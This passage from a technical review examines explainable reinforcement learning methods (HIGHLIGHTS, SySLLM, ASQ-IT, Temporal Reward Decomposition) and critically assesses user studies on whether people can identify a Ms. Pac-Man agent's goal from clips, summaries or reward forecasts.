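The formula sets no maximum distance, so the search returns a clip even when the nearest recorded observation is a poor match. A viewer who sees only the video can't tell a close match from a poor one. The formula also ignores the agent's actions, so the clip may show the agent turning left when it is about to turn right in the situation being explained. A random action during the recording could cause the same mismatch, and might look like a mistake by the agent.

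Poor matches are most likely in rare situations, for which the recording contains few examples or none. These are often the situations that someone debugging an agent cares about most. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022) tested how well people could extrapolate from familiar behaviour to unfamiliar circumstances. Participants watched ten clips of an agent that started in the top-left room of a small maze, then had to recognise how the same agent would behave if it started in the top-right room. Those who watched ordinary clips were right 4% of the time. Clips of critical moments raised this to 15%, and "counterfactual" clips, which the researchers designed to show the agent in less familiar states, raised it to 36%. Each group had only ten people, and the videos did not come from a similarity search, so the percentages are weak evidence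 about DSE's accuracy. But they suggest that people can watch an agent in ordinary conditions and still have a poor idea of what it will do elsewhere.

Viewers could predict what the agent will do in a new state in at least two ways. They could assume that it will repeat what it did in the most similar state they saw, or they could infer its goal and work out how it would pursue that goal in the new state. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) used both ideas to choose examples of behaviour to show people. When nothing in the recording is similar enough, the first method fails, but the second can still work if the viewer has identified the right goal and the agent can pursue it competently in unfamiliar conditions.

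A recording also goes out of date when the agent's policy changes. If a developer retrains the Survive agent to eat dots and keeps the old recording, DSE will show it fleeing from ghosts in a situation where it would now pursue the dots. The same problem could arise within a single training run. Towers and colleagues describe the clips as coming from similar observations "within their training", and an agent early in training may not yet have learned to pursue its goal. A developer can avoid both problems by recording only the finished agent and making a new recording after every change, but this means running the agent again each time.

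## Summaries of an agent's behaviour across many episodes

A trajectory summary is a short selection of clips, or a text, that represents the agent's behaviour as a whole. It stays the same whichever decision a viewer has in mind, whereas a DSE clip depends on the screen that someone wants explained. The difficulty is choosing a few moments out of thousands.

Amir and Amir point out that much of an agent's behaviour is dull, such as a self-driving car sitting in traffic for an hour, so people shown whole episodes may give up before anything important happens. Their algorithm, HIGHLIGHTS, automatically picks which moments to show.

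### How HIGHLIGHTS chooses clips

The algorithm runs the agent for a set number of episodes and scores every state by its importance, the gap between its highest and lowest Q-values. It keeps a fixed-length list of states. Once the list is full, a new state replaces the least important one on it only if the new state is more important.

Each state on the list becomes a clip that includes the play around it. In Amir and Amir's experiments, the algorithm ran 50 episodes and kept five clips of 40 states each: 29 before the important state, the state itself and 10 after it. Most of each clip therefore shows what led up to the decision, whereas a DSE clip shows what followed. To keep clips from overlapping, the algorithm ignores the 50 states after each one it adds, even if one of them is more important.

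The most important states in a game may all look alike, which would make the summary repetitive. A second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, therefore compares each new state only with the most similar state on the list and keeps the more important of the two.

Suppose an Eat Dots agent reaches five states, all more than 50 steps apart, and the summary has room for two clips. The Q-values here are invented.

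| State | Situation | Highest Q-value | Lowest Q-value | Importance | HIGHLIGHTS list afterwards | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV list afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Long row of dots, no ghost near | 8.0 | 7.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Ghost just ahead in a tunnel | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| 3 | Ghost just ahead in the same tunnel | 5.5 | 0 | 5.5 | 2, 3 | 1, 3 |
| 4 | Junction with dots one way and none the other, no ghost near | 7.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 2, 3 | 3, 4 |
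| 5 | Ghosts closing in, energy pill within reach | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2, 3 | 3, 4 |

HIGHLIGHTS keeps two versions of the same scene. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV keeps only one of them and has room for the junction, which replaces state 1 because neither has a ghost nearby. It then discards state 5, which is three times as important as the junction, because the closest match for state 5 is state 3. The order of the states also matters. If the agent had met states 2 and 3 first, they would have filled both places, and none of the others is important enough to replace them.

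### Goals pursued in small steps

The HIGHLIGHTS summary in this example would show Ms. Pac-Man escaping from a ghost twice. The Survive agent would do the same, and so would the Eat Energy Pills and Ghosts agent unless the ghost was blue. All three lose future reward by dying, so a nearby ghost creates a large gap in Q-values for each of them. The importance score can therefore be highest at the moments that least distinguish these goals. It should work better for the Lose a Life agent, which would run into the ghost.

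The Eat Dots agent differs from the others in how steadily it eats, but each step of eating has little importance. In state 1, a wrong turn loses only 0.2, because the dots will still be there when the agent comes back. The agent could eat 40 dots without reaching a state that scores above 0.2. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV can keep such a moment in the summary, as it did with the junction, but only if the agent meets no similar state that is more important.

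High stakes can also be a poor guide to success. *Know your Trajectory* (Clifford, Jay and colleagues, 2025) averaged the same Q-value gap over whole trajectories, including bad ones from early in training. In LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing game, the five trajectories with the highest averages all ran to the 1,000-step time limit. When the researchers multiplied the gap by an estimate of how close the agent was to its goal, the top five took 319 steps on average, and their average reward rose from 117 to 207. The effect was much smaller in a second game, and the researchers did not test whether the new selection helped people. HIGHLIGHTS scores individual states, so the result applies to it only indirectly.

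Amir and Amir acknowledge other limitations. In a game with many possible actions, the action with the lowest Q-value may be one that no sensible agent would consider. The scores also come from the agent's own Q-values, so a poorly trained agent may give low scores to states that people would find important. And the clips don't show how often such states occur, so a viewer can't tell whether a collision with a ghost is typical of the agent.

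### Choosing the better player

Amir and Amir tested whether summaries help people judge an agent's ability. They trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes, whose average scores were 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826. Participants learned the rules, watched summaries of two agents at a time and chose one to play on their behalf. They received a ten-cent bonus for picking the better player.

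In the first experiment, with 40 participants, the odds of choosing correctly were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with randomly chosen clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of play. The clips from the start were especially misleading about the best agent. Amir and Amir suspect that this agent looked reckless because it took more risks early on. In the second experiment, with 48 participants, the odds of choosing correctly between the two weakest agents, which were the hardest to tell apart, were 4.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with HIGHLIGHTS. The other two pairs showed no significant difference.

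The experiments show that the choice of clips affects what people learn about an agent. But all three agents were playing for the same points, and participants knew the rules, so participants were judging how well an agent pursued a known goal. A person can do that by noticing that one agent gets caught more often.

### Summaries written by a language model

Viewers of a video summary still have to work out what the clips have in common. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) gives that task to a language model. The program runs an agent for 50 episodes and uses hand-written rules to turn each observation and action into words. It then sends these descriptions, the reward so far at each point and a prompt to GPT-4 Turbo, which much stronger models have since replaced.

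The model writes ten summaries. The program converts each into a vector, averages the vectors and selects the summary fifth closest to the average. Admoni and colleagues chose the fifth as a compromise, because summaries near the average tended to be general and those farther away tended to focus on particular situations.

Six graduate students in reinforcement learning watched videos of the agents and wrote their own summaries to check the content of SySLLM's. SySLLM's summaries covered 81% of the students' points, and the students accepted 82% of SySLLM's points, with partial matches counting as half. Some errors remained, such as a published summary that describes "70 episodes" when the log contained 50. In the prompt, 70 is the maximum number of steps in an episode.

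Admoni and colleagues then compared SySLLM with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV in a user study. They used three agents in MiniGrid Unlock, a grid puzzle in which the agent must find a key and open a door:

| Agent | Objective | What it can see | Episodes in which it opened the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | Open the door in as few steps as possible | Everything in front of it | 93% |
| Short-sighted | Open the door in as few steps as possible | A 3 × 3 area | 77% |
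| Random | None, since it picks actions at random | Irrelevant to its choices | 0% |

The study recruited 200 people and analysed the answers of 192, after excluding those who failed an attention check or finished in less time than the videos lasted. In the first task, each participant watched two minutes of either the goal-directed or the short-sighted agent, then saw a written and a video summary of that agent. 75.5% chose the text as better for understanding the agent's overall behaviour. Some participants liked that the text interpreted the behaviour for them, and one said it explained turns that had looked random in the video.

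The second task tested whether people could match a summary to its agent. Participants received a summary of each agent in turn, either all as text or all as video, and chose the matching agent from three 20-second videos. Guessing would give 33% accuracy. Admoni and colleagues show the accuracies in a chart and report statistical tests, not percentages, in the text. Accuracy was above the guessing rate for all three agents with both text and video, and the differences between the two were not significant (p = 0.31 for the goal-directed agent, 0.41 for the random one and 0.39 for the short-sighted one).

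The abstract describes SySLLM as performing as well as video or better on this task, but the tests don't establish that it was better for any of the agents, or that the two were equally good. With roughly 96 people in each group, a real difference of ten percentage points could easily have gone undetected. Some of the participants' success may also have come from the first task, in which they studied one of the agents they later had to match.

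### Matching an agent and naming its reward

A person could match all three agents correctly without knowing their goals. According to SySLLM, the short-sighted agent follows the wall on its right, and someone could simply look for that habit in the videos. Knowing that an agent's goal was to open the door quickly would not help someone choose between the goal-directed and short-sighted agents, because they have the same goal and differ mainly in how much they can see.

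People may be able to match two videos of the same agent just by recognising how it moves. To identify its goal, they must also work out from its behaviour what it is rewarded for.

Researchers would also need to change SySLLM before using it in a goal test. Its prompt states that the goal is to maximise reward "by opening the door", so a summary that names this goal may only be repeating the prompt. Even without that line, the log would contain the reward so far. For an Eat Dots agent, that number would rise by one with each dot, and a capable language model could infer the reward function from it. Such a summary might help a developer, but a test participant would only have to recognise an answer the model had already found.

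### Demonstrations chosen for what a viewer believes

HIGHLIGHTS chooses the same clips for everyone, whatever they already believe about the agent. An alternative is to choose the demonstrations that would do most to correct a viewer's beliefs. This approach grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward function that would explain observed behaviour. *Toward robust policy summarization*, by Lage, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, describes earlier research that chose examples on the assumption that people reason this way.

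Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein propose a version that tracks the viewer's uncertainty, in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2025*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025). They model the viewer as someone who holds a range of beliefs about the reward and updates them by Bayes' rule. This imagined viewer expects the agent to favour actions with high Q-values without always taking the best one:

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\alpha Q^{R}(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\alpha Q^{R}(s,a')}}$$

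Here $Q^{R}$ is the Q-value under reward function *R*, and a larger α means that the viewer expects fewer mistakes. The method then scores each possible step of a demonstration:

$$\text{score}(s,a) = \frac{P(a \mid s, R^{*})}{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} P(a \mid s, R_i)}$$

The score is the probability of the action under the true reward function, *R\**, divided by its average probability under *m* reward functions drawn from the viewer's current beliefs. A score above 1 means that seeing the action should make the viewer more confident in the true reward.

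At the junction described at the start, the Eat Dots agent had Q-values of 1.81 for left and 0 for right and up, while the Survive agent had 1.355 for left and right and 0 for up. If α is 2 and the viewer considers these two goals equally likely, the viewer would expect an Eat Dots agent to go left 95% of the time and a Survive agent 48% of the time. If the agent's goal is to eat dots, a left turn scores about 1.3 and raises the viewer's belief in that goal from 50% to 66%. An escape from a ghost would score close to 1 and barely change the viewer's belief, because either agent would almost certainly run. HIGHLIGHTS would probably choose the escape over the left turn.

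A demonstration has many steps, so the method plans a sequence with the highest total score, giving later steps less weight. Choudhury and colleagues report that it beat baseline methods in simulation. In a small grid with three goals of different value, the simulated viewer estimated the rewards more accurately from the method's demonstrations than from ordinary expert demonstrations.

Of the methods discussed here, this one deals most directly with the agent's reward, but its developers had not yet tested it on people, who may not update their beliefs as neatly as the method assumes. It also starts from the true reward function and demonstrates what that function favours. If training went wrong and the agent learned a different goal, the demonstrations could teach a viewer the goal the agent's developers intended instead of the one it has. Someone debugging the agent needs to know that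 the two differ.

### Letting viewers ask for clips

The viewer can also choose which clips to see. In ASQ-IT (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2024), the viewer uses drop-down menus to describe how a clip should begin and end and what should happen in between. For an agent driving on a motorway, they might ask for clips that begin in lane 1 behind another car and end in lane 4. The system turns the request into a logical formula, searches a library of recorded play and shows up to four matching clips at a time.

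Someone unsure whether an agent's goal was Eat Dots or Survive could use such a system to ask for junctions with dots on one side and no ghosts nearby. They would have to think of the question, and an expert would have to define terms such as "dots on the left" in advance. Like DSE, the system can show only what is in its recordings.

Amitai and colleagues first checked whether people without training could understand the queries. They recruited 40 people and analysed the answers of 38. On four of the six multiple-choice questions, about 90% answered correctly, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Most mistakes came from misreading the constraints on the middle of the clip or confusing "behind" with "in front of".

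In a second study, 13 graduate students investigated a driving agent with a planted fault. It drove normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen, then began trying to crash into other cars. The students knew what the agent did after the change and had to find out what triggered it. They watched two clips, proposed an explanation and then checked it using either ASQ-IT or a set of 40 HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips. The maximum score was 3.

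| System | Participants | Average score before using the clips | Average score afterwards | Final answers naming the exact trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQ-IT | 8 | 1.0 | 1.88 | 4 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | 5 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1 |

The groups are too small to estimate the difference reliably, and the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV group started with better guesses, so it had less room to improve. The students' accounts of the task are more informative. Students with ASQ-IT could look for cases that would disprove their guesses, such as a car above another in a different lane. Those with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV had to wait for a relevant clip to appear. One of them said that even 100 videos of the same behaviour would not help, "because I need to refute".

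The same limitation could affect a person trying to identify a goal from a fixed summary. This study did not test that, because the students already knew that the faulty agent was trying to crash. In an earlier exercise, they had to describe how a different agent's behaviour changed, which is closer to naming a goal, but Amitai and colleagues give no separate score for those descriptions.

### Testing summaries on goals

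More recent studies of summaries have also tested things other than whether people can identify an agent's goal. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reports that summaries helped 20 people answer questions about how teams of agents coordinated their tasks. In the *Atlas* study (2026), 14 people reviewed long runs by AI research agents, but the participants had set the research goals themselves. Septon and colleagues came closer to studying goals by combining HIGHLIGHTS clips with charts of reward by source, and other researchers have combined such clips with saliency maps.

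*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, August 2026) proposes judging explanations by whether they help a language model repair a broken agent. Some of the planned faults would change what the agent pursues. In one, the reward for a large treasure falls from 10 to 1.5, so the agent does better by staying near small treasures. Recognising that the agent prefers the small ones would help the language model repair it, but the score depends only on how well the repaired agent performs. The paper describes a design and has no results yet.

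In their October 2025 goal-identification test, Towers and colleagues compared four explanations of single decisions but did not include a summary of an agent's whole policy. The 53.0% accuracy with DSE therefore doesn't show that a clip retrieved for one decision is better than a summary. A summary could do better by showing the agent in several situations, or worse if most of its clips showed the agent escaping from ghosts.

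The test put every agent in each of 20 situations so that people could not work out the answer from the screen alone. A summary isn't tied to one situation, so the test's four agents would yield only four summaries. Besides adding a fifth set of questions, researchers would need to train several agents for each goal, or make several summaries of each agent from separate recordings, to know whether people were recognising the goal or just the quirks of one video.

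## Forecasts of when reward will arrive

In the Ms. Pac-Man test, people identified the agent's goal correctly 34.9% of the time with forecasts from Temporal Reward Decomposition (TRD) and 53.0% of the time with videos. Forecasts did worse even though they should in principle be very direct evidence of an agent's goal. The goals in the test are reward functions, and TRD shows the agent's prediction of its reward, while someone watching a video has to infer the reward from the agent's behaviour.

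### From one number to a forecast

At the junction described earlier, the Eat Dots agent's Q-value of 1.81 for going left combined the rewards for two dots, but a DQN outputs only the total. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, showed how to make the network output the parts. Their proof rests on the linearity of expectation, the rule that the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages:

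$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[R_t + \gamma R_{t+1} + \gamma^{2} R_{t+2} + \cdots\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R_t] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\gamma R_{t+1}] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\gamma^{2} R_{t+2}] + \cdots$$

The left side is the Q-value, and every average assumes that the agent starts in state *s* and takes action *a*. The rule holds even when the rewards depend on one another, as they do in Ms. Pac-Man, where an agent that collides with a ghost earns no reward from later dots.

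A network can't have infinitely many outputs, so TRD gives the expected reward for each of the next *N* timesteps and puts everything after that into one last entry, the remainder:

$$\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R_t],\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\gamma R_{t+1}],\;\; \ldots,\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\gamma^{N-1}R_{t+N-1}],\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{n=N}^{\infty}\gamma^{n}R_{t+n}\Big]\right)$$

A forecast's entries add up to the Q-value, so the agent can still choose its action by comparing totals. The forecast can't be recovered from the Q-value, because many different forecasts have the same total.

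Towers and colleagues illustrate this with a drone that can either go down and collect four coins worth 1 point each, one after another, or go up and collect nothing until it reaches a treasure chest worth 4 points. The discount factor is 0.95.

| Route | Now | 1 step ahead | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps or more | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down (coins) | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |
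| Up (chest) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |

The forecasts show that one route gives reward steadily and the other gives it all at the end. Someone who saw only the two Q-values, which are close, could miss this difference. The forecasts also show why the drone goes down. Both routes are worth 4 points before discounting, but the drone would reach most of the coins sooner than the chest.

### Training the network

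Towers and colleagues found that a TRD network did not learn the right forecast when they trained it by comparing the sum of its entries with the usual DQN target, which is the latest reward plus the discounted Q-value of the next state. This comparison does not penalise errors in timing, so the total can be correct even when the network predicts rewards at the wrong times.

They therefore gave every entry its own target. The reward expected three steps from now should match the reward that the agent will expect two steps ahead once it has taken its next step. So the training program takes the forecast for the next state, discounts it, moves each entry one place later, and puts the reward just received at the front. If $q'_i$ is entry *i* of the forecast for the best action in the next state, the targets are

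$$y_0 = R_t, \qquad y_i = \gamma\, q'_{i-1} \;\text{ for } 1 \le i \le N-1, \qquad y_N = \gamma\,(q'_{N-1} + q'_N)$$

The last target combines two entries because the reward *N* − 1 steps from the next state is *N* steps from this one, so it belongs in the remainder. The program then adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between each entry and its target.

For example, the drone's first move down earns nothing. The next four moves earn a coin each, so the forecast from its new position is (1, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86) with a remainder of 0. Multiplying by the discount factor of 0.95 gives (0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81) and 0. Putting the first move's reward of 0 at the front and adding the last two numbers together gives (0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81), the "down" row in the table.

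A longer forecast needs more outputs, and some tasks take thousands of steps. Towers and colleagues therefore let each entry cover a group of *w* timesteps, so that *N* entries cover the next *N* × *w* steps. With timesteps grouped in pairs, the forecast for going down becomes (0.95, 1.76, 0.81) and the forecast for going up becomes (0, 0, 3.26). Six entries of five timesteps each cover the same period as 30 single-timestep entries, but they don't show when within each group a reward will arrive.

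### Retraining an existing agent

Towers and colleagues trained their TRD agents from published DQN agents for Breakout, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man, using QDagger, a method for transferring one agent's skill to another. Each new agent first learned from a million recorded steps of the old agent's play. It then played for another four million timesteps, with an extra term in its training loss that pushed its choices towards the old agent's.

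The whole process took about seven hours on one Nvidia V100, a data-centre chip from 2017, and ran at 248 steps per second, compared with 274 for an ordinary DQN. In the runs whose scores the researchers list, the students did slightly better than their teachers: 399 against 387 in Breakout, 1,444 against 1,324 in Space Invaders and 2,756 against 2,433 in Ms. Pac-Man. The students had more training, so TRD may not be the reason they improved, but there is no sign that it harmed their play. Forecast lengths from 5 to 25 entries all worked about equally well, but the researchers then used 40 entries for their explanations, which is outside the range they had compared.

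There is less evidence that the forecasts are right about timing. The researchers checked that the student's Q-values came close to the teacher's, but this compares only totals. Their evidence on timing comes from examples. Towers reports that in videos of whole episodes the predicted rewards move towards the present like waves, as they should if the network is predicting a particular event that is getting closer.

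The four agents in the goal-identification test were standard DQNs, which do not output forecasts of when reward will arrive, so the forecasts presumably came from retrained copies. A copy that plays much like the original may still expect rewards at different times.

### Reading a forecast

To make a chart, Towers and colleagues divide out the discount and draw one bar for each of the next 40 timesteps. When the reward at a timestep can only be 0 or 1, the height of its bar is also the probability of a reward at that step, so a bar of 0.8 means an 80% chance.

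In one Space Invaders example, the chart has tall bars at 6 and 15 steps, when the agent expects to shoot an alien. The third and fourth rewards are spread over several lower bars because the agent can't predict their timing as well. In Breakout, a game about breaking bricks with a ball, the bars are about 15 steps apart, roughly the time the ball takes to return to the bricks.

Low bars are ambiguous, however. Suppose exactly one reward will arrive in the next four steps and is equally likely to come at each. The chart shows four bars of 0.25. It would look the same if each step had an independent 25% chance of a reward, in which case the agent might receive several rewards or none. The forecast gives the average reward at each step but leaves out how the steps depend on one another.

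Forecast charts for two actions can also show how choosing one over the other changes the expected rewards. In the submarine game Seaquest, Towers and colleagues compared firing now with doing nothing. In the forecasts, firing brought a reward sooner, waiting brought a similar reward slightly later, and the two were nearly the same after that. A viewer could conclude that waiting would only delay the reward. The goal-identification test used a simpler explanation, with one forecast and a sentence about it.

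### Turning forty numbers into a sentence

The sentence is there because reading the chart requires knowing what an expected reward is. Towers gave the forecast values, rounded to two decimal places, to GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that can process text and images. Towers calls the chart and sentence together TRD Summarisation.

The thesis compares three prompts. The first contains nothing about the game. It tells GPT-4o to describe the pattern of rewards in one sentence, including how far ahead the rewards are, whether they are periodic and whether they are positive or negative. It also includes two short sequences of rewards with example answers. Towers found that GPT-4o rambled without the one-sentence limit and strayed from the task without the examples. GPT-4o also tended to describe the noise around zero, so the prompt tells it to ignore values that are small compared with the rest.

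The second prompt adds the name of the game, what earns a reward, and the fact that an expected reward can be read as a probability. The third also includes the game screen. The table summarises what GPT-4o wrote about three of the forecasts.

| Forecast | No knowledge of the game | Knowledge of the game | Knowledge of the game and the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, one peak of 0.27 | A spike of 0.27 in the third timestep | A brick in 3 timesteps, with "a high level of confidence" | "Highly confident" of a brick in about 2 or 3 timesteps |
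| Space Invaders, one peak of 0.8 | A peak of 0.8 after 2 timesteps | "Highly confident" of shooting an alien in 3 timesteps | An alien most likely in the next timestep, with a confidence of 0.8 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, many peaks | Periodic rewards of 0.8 to 0.96, every 6 or 7 timesteps | Dots likely at nine timesteps from 2 to 34 | Dots likely in 2 and 5 timesteps |

Knowledge of the game makes the sentences easier to understand, since "break a brick" means more to most people than "a reward of 1", but it does not make them more accurate. A peak of 0.27 means a 27% chance of breaking a brick at that step, which is too low to call a high level of confidence. The three sentences about Space Invaders put the same peak at three different times. In Ms. Pac-Man, the nine timesteps listed in one sentence are four steps apart on average, while another sentence describes peaks every six or seven steps,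 perhaps because GPT-4o counted only the tallest. Towers judged the summaries effective on the whole and found that adding the screen changed little. The thesis shows six forecasts and does not score the sentences for accuracy.

Neither the thesis nor the later paper by Towers and colleagues specifies the prompt used in the goal-identification test. This matters because a prompt that describes the reward can give away the goal. If the prompt had stated that the agent earned a reward only for dots, GPT-4o could have written that the agent would soon eat a dot, and participants would only have had to match the word "dot" to the goal. Participants identified the Eat Dots agent 31% of the time, so they probably did not see sentences like that.

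The Ms. Pac-Man prompt printed in the thesis could have had the opposite effect. It describes the game's ordinary rewards for dots, energy pills and ghosts, and both of its model answers are about eating dots. One answer describes a row of equal positive rewards as eating dots at every timestep. The Survive agent earns such a row, so with this prompt GPT-4o might well have written about dots. Participants mistook the Survive agent for an Eat Dots agent 42 times, but the chart alone could also have led them to do so.

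### Half of the Lose a Life agents, and guesswork elsewhere

The table shows how often participants who saw a reward forecast gave each answer, with correct answers in bold. The accuracies come from the published counts.

| Agent's true goal | Answered Eat Dots | Answered Energy Pills and Ghosts | Answered Survive | Answered Lose a Life | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat Dots | **31** | 34 | 32 | 3 | 31.0% |
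| Eat Energy Pills and Ghosts | 27 | **31** | 24 | 15 | 32.0% |
| Survive | 42 | 27 | **27** | 6 | 26.5% |
| Lose a Life | 10 | 16 | 24 | **51** | 50.5% |
| *Times people gave this answer* | *110* | *108* | *107* | *75* | |
| *Share of those answers that were right* | *28%* | *29%* | *25%* | *68%* | |

Lose a Life is the only goal with negative rewards, and Towers and colleagues attribute its higher accuracy to this. A participant could recognise it by noticing that the rewards were below zero, without knowing how often they should arrive. Participants chose Lose a Life for only 8% of the other agents, so a general tendency to pick that answer doesn't explain the higher accuracy.

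Someone who noticed the sign every time and otherwise guessed would identify every Lose a Life agent and a third of the rest. With the four goals equally common, that comes to

$$\frac{1 + \frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{3}}{4} = 50\%$$

Participants scored 35%, so they did not make full use of even the simplest clue in the forecast, its sign. A rough model assumes that people noticed the sign on about a third of the questions and guessed on the rest. Under that model, they would be right about Lose a Life half the time and score about 33% overall, close to the real result. However, the model predicts twice as many mistaken Lose a Life answers as people gave. They may have been reluctant to believe that an agent's goal was to lose a life unless the evidence was plain.

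Participants showed no sign of telling the three positive goals apart. When an agent had one of these goals, participants named one of the three 275 times and were right 89 times, or 32%. Guessing at random among the three would be right 33% of the time.

The wrong answers about the Lose a Life agent also make sense if people missed the sign. The most common wrong answer was Survive, with 24. The Survive and Lose a Life agents' rewards differ only in sign, so their charts can have the same shape on opposite sides of zero.

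This success has limited value for debugging. The developer normally wrote the reward function and so knows whether the reward is negative. Developers are more likely to need help when the agent predicts a reward at the wrong time or when none should come, and the test covered neither case.

### What a trained reader could find in the charts

The low scores on the other three goals do not mean that the forecasts lacked the information. The reward schedules imply quite different charts for the next 40 timesteps:

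| Goal | Rewards in the next 40 timesteps | Chart if the agent could predict perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Eat Dots | About 13 to 20 rewards of 1 | Separate bars of 1, two or three steps apart |
| Eat Energy Pills and Ghosts | Typically one or two rewards of 1, sometimes none | One or two isolated bars, or an empty chart |
| Survive | 0.5 at every timestep while alive | A level row of bars at 0.5 |
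| Lose a Life | −0.5 at every timestep while alive | A row of bars at −0.5 that stops when the agent dies |

A reader who knew these schedules could learn more from the bars than the agent's goal. For the Survive agent, each bar is 0.5 multiplied by the probability that Ms. Pac-Man is still alive at that step, so a bar of 0.4 means the agent predicts an 80% chance of surviving that long. For the Lose a Life agent, a row of bars that shrinks quickly towards zero means the agent predicts it will reach a ghost soon.

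Real forecasts are less certain about timing, which makes two of the goals look alike. Suppose the Eat Dots agent's forecast is one dot every second timestep, with odd and even steps equally likely. The expected reward is then 0.5 at every step, the same as in the Survive agent's forecast when survival is certain. The confusion should be worst at the far end of the chart, where timing is least certain, so a trained reader would look for separate peaks in the first few steps. Participants chose one of these two goals for one of these two agents 132 times, and 74 of those choices were wrong.

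A different problem arises with the Eat Energy Pills and Ghosts agent, which earns a reward every 20 to 30 timesteps on average but may be much further from the next one. If the next pill is 60 steps away and the discount factor is 0.99, as in the retraining experiments, the pill adds about 0.55 to the Q-value. A chart of the next 40 steps doesn't show this amount, which is part of the remainder. A trained reader with only four goals to choose from could still work out that an almost empty chart probably belonged to this agent, but someone without a list of possible goals would learn very little from it.

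A reward within the 40 steps can also be hard to see. If the agent is sure to eat a pill between 25 and 34 steps from now, with each of those ten steps equally likely, the chart shows ten bars of 0.1. A person could easily mistake these for noise. GPT-4o could also disregard them if something nearer produced a taller bar, because it is instructed to ignore comparatively small values.

Towers acknowledges that TRD works best when rewards are frequent. Predicting 100 steps instead of 40 would help, but Towers expects noise to make a much longer forecast hard to interpret. Towers suggests instead learning a function that describes how the Q-value builds up over unlimited time. Grouping timesteps is a simpler way to see further, but no single setting suits all of these goals. With ten steps in each bar, 40 bars would cover 400 steps and would probably include the next pill. But each bar would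 be about 3 to 5 for the Eat Dots agent and 5 for the Survive agent, so the separate peaks that distinguish them would disappear.

The forecasts also don't show what earns each reward. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) describes a closely related method that can forecast events as well as rewards and split each forecast by source. In this test, though, a bar labelled "energy pill" would have nearly revealed the agent's goal.

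### Why participants struggled

Nine participants commented on the forecasts, and eight of them described difficulties. One "hadn't got a clue how to read the charts". Another could not relate the graph to the Pac-Man part of the question. A third understood that the forecast would give the likelihood of reward as a percentage, but did not feel able to identify a strategy from it without knowing more mathematics. Only one was positive, writing that it seemed a better way to see into the agent's "mind". Participants overall also rated this explanation the lowest of the four.

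Towers concludes that the survey probably didn't explain the charts well enough, that participants lacked the skills to interpret them, or both. The sentence from GPT-4o was supposed to solve this problem. But if it only repeated the pattern in the chart, people no longer had to read the bars but still had to work out what the pattern meant for the goal. Thinking for longer doesn't seem to have helped, since right and wrong answers took similar amounts of time.

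One participant's comment suggests a more specific difficulty. They found the information harder to take in because "you don't know what their goal is". Someone who knows that an agent's goal is to eat dots can see why its chart has frequent peaks. But the test required people to infer the goal from the chart, by imagining the rewards that each of four goals would produce and deciding which set looked most like it.

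People without technical training can work out behaviour from rewards when the task is simple enough. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) gave 15 people descriptions of what a robot or self-driving car was supposed to achieve and asked them to choose the matching behaviour from three videos. Each description was either a goal, written as a list of facts that should be true at the end, or a table of rewards, such as 50 points for ending the task while holding a suitcase. Each person did this for three tasks with both kinds of description.

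Participants chose the right video 93.3% of the time from goals (42 of 45 answers) and 91.1% of the time from rewards (41 of 45). Guessing would give 33%. The differences in time and reported effort were not significant either, though 80% of participants said the rewards were more challenging.

Another 15 people had to write a description that would produce the behaviour in a video. They succeeded in 47% of cases with rewards and 18% with goals. The goals failed mostly because people listed things that were true partway through the task but not at the end. When Rani and colleagues changed the videos to show which facts stopped being true, five new participants did about equally well with both (67% with rewards and 73% with goals). In the original version, rewards took people nearly twice as long to write as goals and took more effort.

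These results make it less likely that a general inability to understand rewards caused the low scores in Ms. Pac-Man. Several differences between the two tests would have helped Rani and colleagues' participants. Each reward was labelled with what earned it, and people first watched a demonstration in which the points added up as the robot moved. They also reasoned from a known objective to behaviour, whereas the Ms. Pac-Man participants had to work out the objective from unlabelled rewards. Rani and colleagues used small tasks with no randomness and call their findings preliminary, so their 91% is not a realistic target for Atari games.

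A new survey could test some of these differences by showing participants a sample chart for each goal before they began. This would show whether they had trouble reading the charts or imagining what each goal's rewards would look like. Towers also suggests playing a video of the agent's past behaviour alongside a description of its expected rewards, so that a viewer could see Ms. Pac-Man eat a dot just as a peak arrived. Because people did much better with video than with forecasts, this test would need a group who saw only the video, to find out whether the forecast added anything.

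## Expected reward split by source

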